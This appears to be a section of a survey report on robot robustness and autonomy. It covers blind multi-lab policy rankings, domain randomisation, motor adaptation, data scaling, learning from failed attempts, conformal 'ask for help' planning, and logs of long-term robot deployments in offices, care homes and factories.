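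This can happen unintentionally if a company picks homes that are available for short rental, large enough for a film crew and close to its offices. The writer at 新浪科技 thought that the homes in Figure's video still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. Figure also placed the toys and towels before each trial, so the robots didn't have to cope with whatever a family had left on the floor. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) concludes that a substantial gap remains between such demonstrations and dependable housework.

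### Blind tests across laboratories

Outsiders can make these choices instead of developers. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) set up such a scheme at seven universities, each with the same type of robot arm on a movable table. An evaluator requests two policies from a central server and receives them without their names. The evaluator then arranges any scene, writes any instruction and runs both policies in turn from nearly the same starting conditions. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better one and explains why.

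The scheme then has to turn these choices into a ranking. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that evaluators prefer A to B at

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Two equally good policies each win half the time, and a policy that is one point better than its opponent wins about 73% of the time. This assumes that every comparison is made under the same conditions, but here the tasks vary widely. If both policies nearly always fail at a task, for example, the result is little help in judging which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore also estimate how hard different groups of tasks are and how well each policy suits them. They use only the evaluators' preferences for this, so nobody has to label the tasks.

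The researchers tested the scheme on seven policies with 612 pairwise comparisons. After each comparison, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 attempts. The researchers treated the ranking by average score across all attempts as the true ranking. Rankings based only on the pairwise comparisons came closer to the true ranking than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

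That comparison somewhat favours the new scheme, because the "true" ranking comes from the same scenes and tasks as the pairs, while the conventional test used different ones. Still, a policy meant to work in many places needs to be tested in many places, even if that makes the conditions less uniform.

Blind testing also protects against conflicts of interest. Karl Pertsch, one of the scheme's main developers, had helped create the policy that performed best. Since evaluators didn't know which policy they were running, they couldn't easily favour his. But Atreya and colleagues haven't tested what would happen if evaluators deliberately gave false ratings. Developers can keep their models on their own servers, so a company can enter one without handing it over.

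The scheme ranks policies against each other, so the best of seven could still be unreliable. Evaluators tend to choose tasks that suit what current policies can do, so average scores from different years may not be comparable. Unlike the simulated tests, the scheme can't isolate the effect of a moved camera or object, because everything varies at once. The arms also stay on their tables during a task, so they never have to find their way around a home.

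The scheme would be hard to extend to whole robots. Evaluators can remain unaware of which policy they are testing only because every policy runs on the same arm. A family that lent its home for a test would recognise a Figure humanoid on sight. Outsiders could still choose the homes and count the successes, even if they knew whose robot they were testing.

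## Experiments on training robots to withstand change

If a company's robot vacuum fails when the dock moves, the company could train a better one by moving the dock thousands of times in a simulator, teaching the software to infer changes from the robot's own movements, collecting recordings from more homes, or letting the robot learn from its failed trips. Researchers have tested all four methods, mostly on other robots and tasks. Each method still leaves some failures, so researchers have also worked on robots that recognise when to ask for help.

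### Randomising the simulator

Simulators make training data easy to produce, but their images and physics differ from real ones. One solution, called domain randomisation, is to vary the simulator so widely that the real world falls within the range of variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this could work for tasks that need precision. They trained neural networks to locate a small object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single camera image. The simulated scenes were not meant to look realistic. For each training image, the software randomised the colours and patterns of every surface, changed the lights, shifted the camera slightly and added up to ten distractor objects.

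On 480 real webcam images, the networks located the objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter. The researchers then removed one kind of variation at a time from the training images and measured the average error on real ones.

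| Training images | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variations | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.4 cm |
| No random image noise | 1.4 cm | 1.9 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Camera always in the same place | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
| No distractors | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm | 7.4 cm |

A network trained on thousands of random textures, without any distractors, did almost as well as the others when the object was alone, but its error was four times as large when other objects were on the table. The protection was fairly specific to the changes included in training. The height of the table never varied, for example, so the networks were not prepared for a higher one.

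Later researchers randomised more than images. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes one group that varied the simulator's physics to train an arm to move objects, another that used data from real robots to adjust the range of the variations, and a third that made the simulated conditions gradually harder. Researchers still use randomisation. Liang and colleagues, for example, added virtual robots to CogACT2's training images.

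Developers who use randomisation still need to know what the real conditions are like. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually start by building a simulator that resembles the real environment and calibrating it, so that the random variations cover what the robot will meet. A robot vacuum trained with randomly placed docks could cope with a dock on the other side of the room, but perhaps not with one inside a cupboard, unless its training had included cupboards.

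The method can also make a robot too cautious. If a walking robot has to use the same policy on ice and carpet and can't tell which it is on, it may learn to shuffle on both.

### Adapting within a second

A robot can avoid this compromise if it can work out what it is walking on. When its software commands a leg to move, the actual movement depends on friction, load and motor strength, so the robot's recent movements contain information about all three. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this information to train a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms, with a method called rapid motor adaptation (RMA).

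The training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the simulator supplies the true conditions e, which are 17 numbers for things such as friction, load and motor strength. One network, μ, compresses them into eight numbers, z. The policy π then chooses the next joint positions from the robot's current state x, its previous action and z:

zₜ = μ(eₜ)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

A real robot can't measure most of e, so in the second stage another network learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator provides the correct z, which is used to correct each estimate. As in DAgger, this network trains on the movements that result from its own imperfect estimates. On the real robot, it updates z ten times a second, while the policy outputs joint positions 100 times a second.

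Estimating z is easier than estimating the conditions themselves. For example, a heavier load and weaker motors might both make the legs lag, and the robot doesn't need to distinguish them if the right response is the same.

The researchers compared several policies in simulation, in conditions that changed during the walk and ranged slightly beyond those used in training.

| Policy | Success rate |
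|---|---|
| Receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Randomised training only | 62.4% |
| Estimates friction, load and so on directly | 56.5% |
| RMA with adaptation switched off | 52.1% |

A policy given the true conditions scored 13.8 percentage points higher than one that had only randomised training. RMA, which was not given the conditions, scored 11.1 points higher than the same baseline. The policies had the same network design and rewards, so adaptation is the most likely reason for the difference.

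The physical robot crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped round its feet, in 90% of runs. The estimate of z changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. The robot also carried loads of up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although it had trained with no more than six. It walked down stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials without having trained on stairs. Most of the indoor results come from only five trials each, but they show that a robot can cope with some conditions that nobody simulated. Mud and stairs probably disturb the legs in much the same way as the bumps and slippery patches in the simulator.

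The robot had no camera, so it could respond to a step only after its foot had come down. It sometimes fell on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once. Researchers have since used the same two-stage training for two-legged robots and robot hands. But the method works only for changes that quickly affect how the robot moves. For example, a robot vacuum may be able to detect thick carpet from half a second of wheel movement, but it can't use that movement to work out where its dock has gone.

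### More places or more demonstrations

Recordings from real places include differences that no developer thought to simulate. But they take time to make, so a company has to choose between visiting more places and recording more in each one. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes the most thorough comparison of the two, with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 attempts by a physical robot.

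In the main experiment, people used hand-held grippers to demonstrate pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. The researchers trained separate policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places, using from a small fraction to all of the demonstrations. They tested every policy in eight new places with new objects. They ran the policies in random order from identical starting arrangements, which made it harder for the scorer to favour one.

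The robot's scores kept improving as places were added, but more demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 places. In a related test with 16 places and four objects in each, going from 800 demonstrations to more than 6,400 made almost no difference. New places were harder for the robot than new objects.

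The researchers then applied their recipe of 32 places and 50 demonstrations to two other tasks. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In new places, the robot folded a towel in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged a charger in 90%. With 40 attempts per task, chance could move these rates by about ten points, and results also varied a good deal from place to place.

The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law,

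1 − score = β · Xᵅ

where X is the number of places and α is negative. For the mouse task, the score was 0.933 with 32 places, and the researchers predict that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191. These two figures imply that halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many places. This is an extrapolation from six data points that the researchers left for others to check, but if it is right, the last few failures are by far the most expensive to remove.

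Thirty-two places were enough only because the image network had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary pictures. On the water task, the policy scored 0.90 with that network and 0.03 when the network was trained from scratch. In Physical Intelligence's later experiment with up to 104 locations, π0.5 also improved with more locations and did badly without its broader training.

Each of the four policies could do only one task, so the recipe extends narrow autonomy to more places but not to more tasks. The researchers believe that handling more tasks would take data from thousands of them. The policies' tasks were also short. On Figure's longer towel-folding task, robots with far more training data succeeded in only 62% of trials.

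### Learning from the robot's own attempts

DAgger needs an expert to correct the robot's mistakes. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence that also learns from uncorrected attempts, including failed ones.

After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. A second network, V, learns from these records to predict how the rest of an attempt will go. Each step costs one point and a failure costs many, so if the network expects success in 100 steps, V is −100. The software then calculates the advantage of what the robot did over the next N steps:

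A = (points over those N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

If V rises from −100 to −60 over ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 60 + 100 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps further ahead than expected. If the robot drops the shirt and V falls to −130 instead, the advantage is −40.

The software labels a movement positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise, except that it always labels human corrections positive. The policy trains on all the movements with their labels, so it learns what both good and bad ones look like. When the robot is working, the software sets the label to positive, and the policy produces movements like the better ones in its data.

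RECAP more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The clearest experiment used one orange T-shirt. The researchers laid it out in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Practice can therefore remove a specific fault. But the shirt started in the same position in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to other shirts or positions.

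The training also took 1,200 attempts, and people had to judge the results and reset the scene. Learning to assemble cardboard boxes took more attempts, with 600 unaided and 360 corrected in each of two rounds. The robot's output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Because RECAP retrains the policy between rounds, the robot can't correct a fault on the day it first appears.

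Newer work addresses some of these limits. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a faster way for robots to learn precise tasks as they practise. Its π0.7 model also trains on failed attempts, labelled by how well each one went, and the company reports that this one general model performs as well as versions specialised for single tasks. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), by another team, adapts RECAP to humanoids that work in shops.

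A robot can learn in this way only from failures that have already happened. If the average owner moves the dock once every three years, a single vacuum would get almost no practice. A company that pooled data from 100,000 vacuums would record about 90 moved docks a day, so a large fleet can learn from rare changes much more easily than one robot can.

### Asking for help

A robot that recognised a likely failure in time could stop and ask for help. The network V might serve as an alarm, since its predictions dropped when the robot made a mistake, but Amin and colleagues used it only for training. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that decides when to ask and comes with a mathematical guarantee.

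KnowNo is for robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls, and one is metal. The model writes four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and assigns a confidence to each. Language models can be confident and wrong, and KnowNo adjusts for this with a technique called conformal prediction.

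The developers first collect N example situations and mark the right answer in each. For every example, they compute one minus the model's confidence in the right answer, and they sort these scores from lowest to highest. If ε is the failure rate they are willing to accept, the cut-off q is the score at position

(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

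With 99 examples and an accepted failure rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps all options with a confidence of at least 0.3. If its model gave 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.4 to the metal one, the robot would keep both and have to ask.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new situation is drawn from the same distribution as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined list. The chance that it is no higher than the cut-off is then at least 90%, which means that

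P(the right answer is among the options kept) ≥ 1 − ε

This holds even if the model's confidences are poor, but with a poor model the robot has to ask for help more often. In one test, where the target was to choose the right plan 85% of the time, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with its usual language model and 86% with GPT-3.5, but it met the target with both.

The assumption fails for longer jobs because each action affects which situations come next. Ren and colleagues solved this by treating a whole job as one example and scoring it by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. They tested this on an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target of completing 75% of jobs. In 50 trials, the arm completed 74% of the jobs, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92% of the trials. Each question is an intervention, so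 the robot became more reliable but not much more autonomous.

In an office kitchen, a robot with a target of choosing the right plan 85% of the time did so 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The 85% guarantee covers the choice of plan, not whether the arm can carry it out. It also assumes that the robot identifies the objects correctly and that the person answers correctly.

Distribution shift undermines the counting argument. A robot vacuum's developers might collect all their examples in homes where the dock stayed in one place, so the model learns to give 95% confidence to the dock's place on the map. After the owner moves the dock, the model still gives the old location 95% confidence, which leaves only one option, and the robot drives off without asking. If such cases made up 10% of its jobs and it failed all of them, a success rate of 85% on the rest would become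 76.5% overall.

New examples would restore the guarantee, but someone has to realise that the old ones no longer apply and then label the new ones. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took Ren and colleagues about four hours. KnowNo detects ambiguous instructions well in familiar conditions, but it is much less dependable when conditions have changed in ways the model cannot detect.

### Whether scale will close the gap

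All these methods need data, and roboticists disagree about whether much more of it would produce general autonomy. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called it "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley professor who doubted Tau's cleaning humanoids, expects it to take much longer.

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need data that combines video with motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of covered about one year. He argues that simulation can't fill the gap because it works for walking and flying but not for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can cause a robot to drop a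 glass. He argues that online video can't fill it either, because software can't recover precise finger movements from flat images.

Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough for paid work and collect data as they do it. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting packages. He has a stake in this approach, but he concedes that models trained on enough data will eventually win, and disagrees with Huang about when that will happen.

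The figure of 100,000 years comes from an analogy with language models, and nobody knows how much data a general robot needs. One afternoon of recordings was enough for a robot to learn to unplug chargers in most new places. But a general robot might need more data than the analogy suggests, because it has to control hands, which a chatbot does not.

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba and other robots, thinks humanoid developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argued that learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had first found good ways to capture and prepare those signals, which nobody has done for touch. Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids mainly on video of people working, which doesn't record what the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand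 sense. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips. He predicts that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

Generalist AI, a Californian startup, offers the most direct reply to Goldberg. It trained its GEN-0 model on more than 270,000 hours of recordings of physical work, or about 31 years, according to *Training power laws translate to robotics*. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters stopped learning from new data, while larger ones kept improving. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the company presents this improvement as predictable, as it has been for language models. GEN-1 followed in April 2026, five months after GEN-0. Sacra, which researches private companies,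 puts GEN-1's training data at over half a million hours, or about 57 years.

If Generalist's data kept growing by the same percentage every five months, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about five years. If Generalist instead kept adding the same number of hours every five months, reaching that amount would take about 1,600 years. Much of the dispute depends on which projection is closer to the truth, and two data points aren't enough to tell. Some of the hours come from devices worn by people doing everyday activities, so they don't contain the robot motor commands that Goldberg was counting. But they are much cheaper to collect than recordings of remotely operated robots, and Goldberg's essay doesn't consider this source.

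The espresso robots are evidence against a strong version of Brooks's argument. They sensed only camera images and the positions of their joints and grippers, yet they pressed ground coffee flat and locked the filter into the machine with a success rate above 90%. Many useful jobs can evidently be done without a sense of touch. This doesn't refute his prediction about humanoids, since the espresso robots were pairs of arms fixed in place with simple two-fingered grippers. The woman with numb fingertips also lit her match, but she took four times as long, and a factory might not accept a worker that slow.

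Results from 2026 show high reliability and broad ability, but not yet in the same test. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that GEN-1 can also improvise after a disruption. However, Generalist adapts the model to each customer's job by recreating the work with the customer's own parts and using about an hour of robot data. This is narrow autonomy with very little preparation, and it may be worth more commercially than general autonomy that often fails. Robots were less reliable in the broader tests. Figure's humanoids failed nearly half their trials in unfamiliar homes, and π0.7 needed coaching to use a new appliance well. The Decoder reports that Physical Intelligence credits π0.7's abilities more to its training recipe than to its network design, so how developers label and combine data may matter more than how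 much they have.

Generalist AI expects each new generation of its models to master harder tasks, as happened with language models. Radical Ventures, one of its investors, reports that GEN-1.5 was still improving smoothly after eight months of training. But smooth improvement can be slow when performance is already high. If general models followed the same curve as the policy that moved the computer mouse, going from 90% to 99% would take about 80 times as many training places, and reaching 99.9% would take 80 times as many again. According to The Robot Report, Generalist acknowledges that some tasks need a success rate above 99%. Docking is probably one of them, because a vacuum that docked once a day with 99% reliability would be stranded three or four times a year.

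## Robots left to run for weeks or months

In most tests so far, people reset the room after each attempt. A robot that stays in one building for weeks has to cope with changes made by staff and cleaners, changing sunlight, and wear in its own parts. Several research groups have run such deployments, and their logs record how often the robots stopped, why, and who got them moving again.

### Maps for a changing building

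A robot can keep updating its map as the building changes, or its designers can limit the map to things that rarely move. Wyeth and Milford (2009), in *Towards Lifelong Navigation and Mapping in an Office Environment*, tried constant updating with RatSLAM, a form of SLAM modelled on the brain circuits that rats use to find their way. Their wheeled robot stored a camera view of each place and links to neighbouring places. If a door was open one day and closed the next, the robot stored both views at the same spot. It changed its estimated pose only after several familiar views in a row agreed. The software thinned out stored places where they became crowded, so the map grew with the area explored but not with time.

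In an 11-day test at the University of Queensland, the robot made mock deliveries for 37 hours, spread over day and night. People, furniture and trolleys moved around, and the light near the windows changed. After eight days, the researchers carried the robot to a second building and set up its charging station there, but gave its software no information about the move. The robot had no route to its old delivery points, so it began to explore, mapped the new building and found the charger. Back in the first building, it worked out where it was and resumed its original deliveries.

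The robot completed 1,177 of 1,178 trips, including trips to recharge. On the other trip, it lost its position in a large open laboratory, got stuck in a corner and ran out of time. Of these deployments, this one came closest to testing a moved dock. The test was still easier than one with the dock moved across a room, because the software had no route to the old position and so couldn't keep sending the robot back there. An experimenter also supervised the robot whenever it was running.

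Most later projects put only fixed structures on the map. Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots, wheeled robots without arms, escorted visitors and carried objects around office buildings. In *Localization and Navigation of the CoBots Over Long-term Deployments*, Biswas and Veloso took the walls from the architects' plans and left out everything movable, so moving a chair or closing a door couldn't make the map wrong. The robots located themselves with a laser scanner, a depth camera and a refined version of Monte Carlo localisation.

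The American company Willow Garage used a similar division for the PR2, a wheeled robot with arms. *The Office Marathon* (Marder-Eppstein, Berger and colleagues, 2010) describes how the robot used a fixed map for Monte Carlo localisation and a separate three-dimensional grid of its surroundings, with each cell marked occupied, free or unknown. The robot drove 26.2 miles (42 km) around an office in about 30 hours, although people sometimes crowded round it or cornered it on purpose.

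### Where the CoBots got lost

Between September 2011 and January 2013, the CoBots drove 131 km in 1,082 deployments. Biswas and Veloso recorded every place where someone had to correct a robot's position, and divided the number of corrections at each place by the number of visits. The errors clustered in a few places. On the floor the robots used most, the worst region had 10 errors in 263 visits, or 3.8%. Many other areas differed a lot from the map or changed constantly, mostly without causing trouble.

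Open areas such as cafés and atriums remained difficult. The laser reached only four metres, so the robots mostly detected chairs, tables and people there instead of walls. Adding the furniture to the map wouldn't have helped for long, because people would have moved it by the next day.

During an open house, a CoBot was crossing a bridge with glass walls, which its sensors couldn't detect, and wheel slip left it without an accurate measure of how far it had travelled. Its software mistook a group of visitors at the far end for a real wall nearby, so the robot misjudged its position and stopped. The museum robots of the 1990s had faced the same problem.

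Other failures had little to do with the map. Direct sunlight blinded the sensors, and a robot that was still blinded after five minutes emailed the researchers. Bumps in the floor briefly disconnected the sensors and motors from the computer, until the researchers made the robots slow down before each bump. On one robot, the laser failed and its readings showed no obstacles. The robot hit the corner of a wall, and a bystander pressed the emergency stop.

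By November 2014, four CoBots had driven 1,006 km in 3,199 deployments. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that 94% of these deployments needed no correction to the robot's position. The rest needed 222 corrections in total, or about one for every 4.5 km driven across all deployments. More than 80% of the corrections came within the first half-kilometre, which the researchers attribute largely to operators entering the wrong starting position. This figure is weaker support for their explanation than it seems, because the average deployment covered only about 300 metres, so many ended before the half-kilometre mark.

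In February 2014 the researchers switched to a method that uses unmapped objects, such as chairs, to track the robot's movement over short periods and still uses walls to place it on the map. The average distance between corrections rose from 4.79 to 8.13 km. On a floor where most readings came from unmapped objects, it rose from 0.62 to 4.42 km. The two methods ran in different years, so other improvements may also have contributed.

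One occupant blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes. The planning software allowed only for people blocking a corridor, so the robot waited and then emailed for help. The researchers responded by making the robots drive more slowly, and so more quietly, past that person's office.

### Charging with and without people

When the PR2's battery ran low, the robot drove to a charging point and emailed for someone to plug it in, then emailed again to be unplugged when the battery was full. It couldn't have finished the marathon without this help, although Marder-Eppstein and colleagues describe the run as free of human intervention. The CoBots also relied on people to connect and disconnect their chargers. By the end of the 131 km, Biswas and Veloso considered having to unplug the robots by hand the main obstacle to using them more.

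*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes four robot deployments from a European research project. Two were in offices, where robots checked fire doors and looked for unusual activity, and two were in a large care home in Vienna, where they guided visitors and accompanied walking therapy. The robots used a fixed laser map and Monte Carlo localisation. They docked by themselves to charge, and while a robot was docked, the software reset its pose to the dock's known position, so errors could build up only between charges. As with household robots that use the dock as a reference point, this works only as long as nobody moves the dock.

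Sobi, a guide robot at Leibniz University Hannover, used cameras and a LiDAR to map its surroundings and locate itself, but its localisation programs shut down during charging. Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (*Sobi*, 2021) hung a poster full of pictures and text above the dock so that the cameras would recognise the place as soon as the robot left it. The poster helps only while it stays in place, because the robot might mistake a new place for the old one if someone moved the poster along with the dock.

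Sobi docked in 27 of 28 attempts. After the failure, it shut down and someone had to switch it back on by hand. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 82% to 99.9%.

### Lifetime and autonomy percentage

Hawes and colleagues used two measures of endurance. Total system lifetime is how long a robot stays available for autonomous work before it fails beyond recovery or needs expert help that it didn't ask for. Autonomy percentage is the share of its permitted working time, usually office hours, that it spends on tasks:

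A% = time spent on tasks / time allowed for autonomous operation

Either measure can mislead on its own. A robot that sat on its dock for a month would have a lifetime of a month but an autonomy percentage of zero. If an engineer had to restart a robot every hour, its autonomy percentage could be high even though its lifetime was only an hour. Neither measure covers how well the robot did its tasks.

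| | Care 2014 | Security 2014 | Care 2015 | Security 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |
| Distance | 27.9 km | 20.6 km | 23.4 km | 44.3 km |
| Separate runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Total lifetime of all runs | 20 days 19 hours | 21 days | 27 days 8 hours | 35 days 3 hours |
| Longest lifetime | 7 days 3 hours | 6 days 19 hours | 15 days 6 hours | 28 days |
| Autonomy percentage | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |

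Altogether, the robots completed 8,444 tasks and travelled 116 km in 104 days. In 2014, crashes and deadlocks in the project's own software caused most of the failures. After the researchers made the software more robust, the robots ran for much longer. Of the seven runs in 2015, one ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two because of bugs in the project's software, and four because of other software or hardware faults. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. None of these causes was a moved object or an outdated map.

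Sobi patrolled one floor for 66.6 km over 12 working days, with an autonomy percentage of 69% and a longest lifetime of 90.6 hours. Its autonomy percentage was higher than that of the STRANDS robots, but its longest lifetime was shorter. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Sobi could patrol whenever it wasn't charging, while the STRANDS robots had various tasks with set times.

A robot can be idle for much of a long deployment. Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024), in *AutoInspect*, ran a four-legged inspection robot for 49 days at a robotics test site in England and for 35 days in the hall of the JET fusion reactor. It navigated with a LiDAR map and docked by itself. Excluding minor interventions such as map edits, they report an average of 78 hours between interventions at the test site and 140 hours at JET, but these hours include nights and time on the dock. The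 robot spent only 13 hours on missions at the test site, with 13 of these interventions, and 19.5 hours at JET, with six. It therefore needed help about once per hour of work at the test site and once every three and a quarter hours at JET.

The long runs exposed faults that a short trial would probably have missed. At the test site, the robot's computer slowed as it heated up, which eventually triggered a bug in the localisation software. At JET, another bug sometimes shut everything down when operators reconnected to the robot, which they did more often because building work kept disrupting the schedule.

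Parts also wear out. *ALFRED* (2026) describes a plant-monitoring robot whose battery weakened during the field trials until a charge lasted only about 30 minutes. A survey that had taken one day then took three, and winter weather left few suitable days for collecting data.

The number of interventions also doesn't show how much work each one takes. The forest-surveying robots in *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) drove themselves for more than 80% of the distance and 90% of the mission time. Most interventions required less than 20 seconds or five metres of manual driving.

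### Recovering from failures

The robots needed help less often because their software tried standard remedies first. When the PR2 couldn't find a path, it deleted distant obstacles from its current map and turned on the spot to scan again. If this failed, it deleted nearer obstacles and turned again before giving up. However, it couldn't reliably detect when it was physically stuck, because an alarm based on wheel odometry went off too often.

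Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if no other failure followed within one minute or one metre, and Stuede and colleagues used a similar rule. The table gives the counts for the two STRANDS deployments in 2015 and for Sobi.

| Robot | Problem | Remedy | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRANDS | Bumper pressed | Ask people to push the robot clear | 325 | 54% |
| STRANDS | No valid path | Retry, reverse along the route, or ask for help | 1,700 | 42% |
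| STRANDS | Stuck on carpet | Send higher speeds to the motors | 263 | 6% |
| Sobi | No valid path | Wait and retry | 194 | 71% |
| Sobi | No valid path | Reverse | 41 | 49% |
| Sobi | Position uncertain | Rotate slowly | 76 | 84% |
| Sobi | Position uncertain | Restart localisation and rotate | 12 | 67% |
| Sobi | Program not working | Restart it | 32 | 63% |
| Sobi | Other remedies failed | Ask a supervisor | 9 | 100% |

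The robot could try several times before one attempt worked, so a low success rate doesn't mean that it usually stayed stuck. The STRANDS robots recovered 900 times in about 62 days, or more than 14 times a day, from failures that could each have ended a run. In the security deployment, the recoveries clustered near doors and desks, much like the CoBots' errors. The STRANDS robots also logged how long each stretch of a route took and how often they got through, and used these records to avoid stretches where they had failed before.

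All 177 successful recoveries from a pressed bumper required a person, because a safety switch stopped the robot from driving itself clear. People gave this help nearly three times a day across the two deployments. Requests for it don't interrupt total system lifetime, so a robot could reach 28 days while passers-by regularly freed it.

Sobi sent its requests for help to a list of supervisors, who could drive it remotely or mark its position on the map, usually in under a minute. It typically needed help because of closed fire doors, obstacles, or doors that had been closed during mapping but were now open. Sobi also needed four interventions that it hadn't requested, three for software faults and one for the failed docking. In total, people had to help it 13 times in 12 working days.

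### Longer runs with learned policies

All the robots above navigated with maps and conventional planning software. Published runs with learned policies are usually shorter. *Habilis-β* (2026), for example, describes an endurance test that typically lasts one hour. Each time the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it counts as an intervention.

*Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports six outdoor runs of more than an hour each, over three days. The robot finished all six but needed a person's help in two. In one, a misplaced traffic cone blocked the robot's path where the researchers had turned off obstacle avoidance to keep it from straying onto the road. In the other, the robot would have had to enter the oncoming lane to pass a parked truck, but it couldn't detect fast-moving cars. Neither problem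 was a failure of the learned policy, which controlled the robot's legs and wheels.

A robot arm can need repeated retraining even for one job. Siemens engineers adapted π0.5 to put bags of accessories into boxes at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes their rounds of data collection, training and testing, which produced 2,535 recordings totaling about ten hours. It also describes failures that kept recurring.

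*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a way to do more of this retraining without new demonstrations. Up to 96 robots shared a policy and pooled their attempts. When an attempt failed, the software searched for successful ones that had passed through a similar situation and gave those more weight in training. On two robots that hadn't supplied training data, the success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Each robot had a fault about once every 35 hours on average, or one every 22 minutes across the fleet, and faults took up 1.3% of the robots' time. But people still reset the scenes and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded, so the robots didn't work for 35 hours without human help.

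The Chinese company Agibot has broadcast its G2 robots at work. *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026) reports that several of them worked on an electronics inspection line for six days in June 2026. They processed 17,625 pieces in more than 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99%, which would mean about two failures. In November, six of the robots spent 24 hours working in a Shanghai convenience store that stayed open to customers. *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长* (孙 and 游, 2026) gives the company's count of 1,730 tasks, including receiving 683 customers. *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that two of the six didn't perform well enough to be kept on. Neither the piece count nor the task count shows how often people stepped in. The store is a better test of general autonomy than the inspection line, but 24 hours is too short to show how robots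 cope with weeks of change.

### Chosen buildings and helpful staff

The research deployments provide good evidence about how robots cope with unplanned change, and their logs include failures that a demonstration video could leave out. But the deployments cover few robots, mostly in the researchers' own buildings or at partner organisations. Marder-Eppstein and colleagues considered only buildings that meet modern American accessibility rules, which guarantee a minimum doorway width. Hawes and colleagues kept their robots to routes known to be safe and marked areas they must not enter. Stuede and colleagues planned for Sobi to move between buildings and the open air, but it could not cross door sills two to three centimetres high. Its long test took place on one floor during the pandemic, when visitors were not allowed to touch it.

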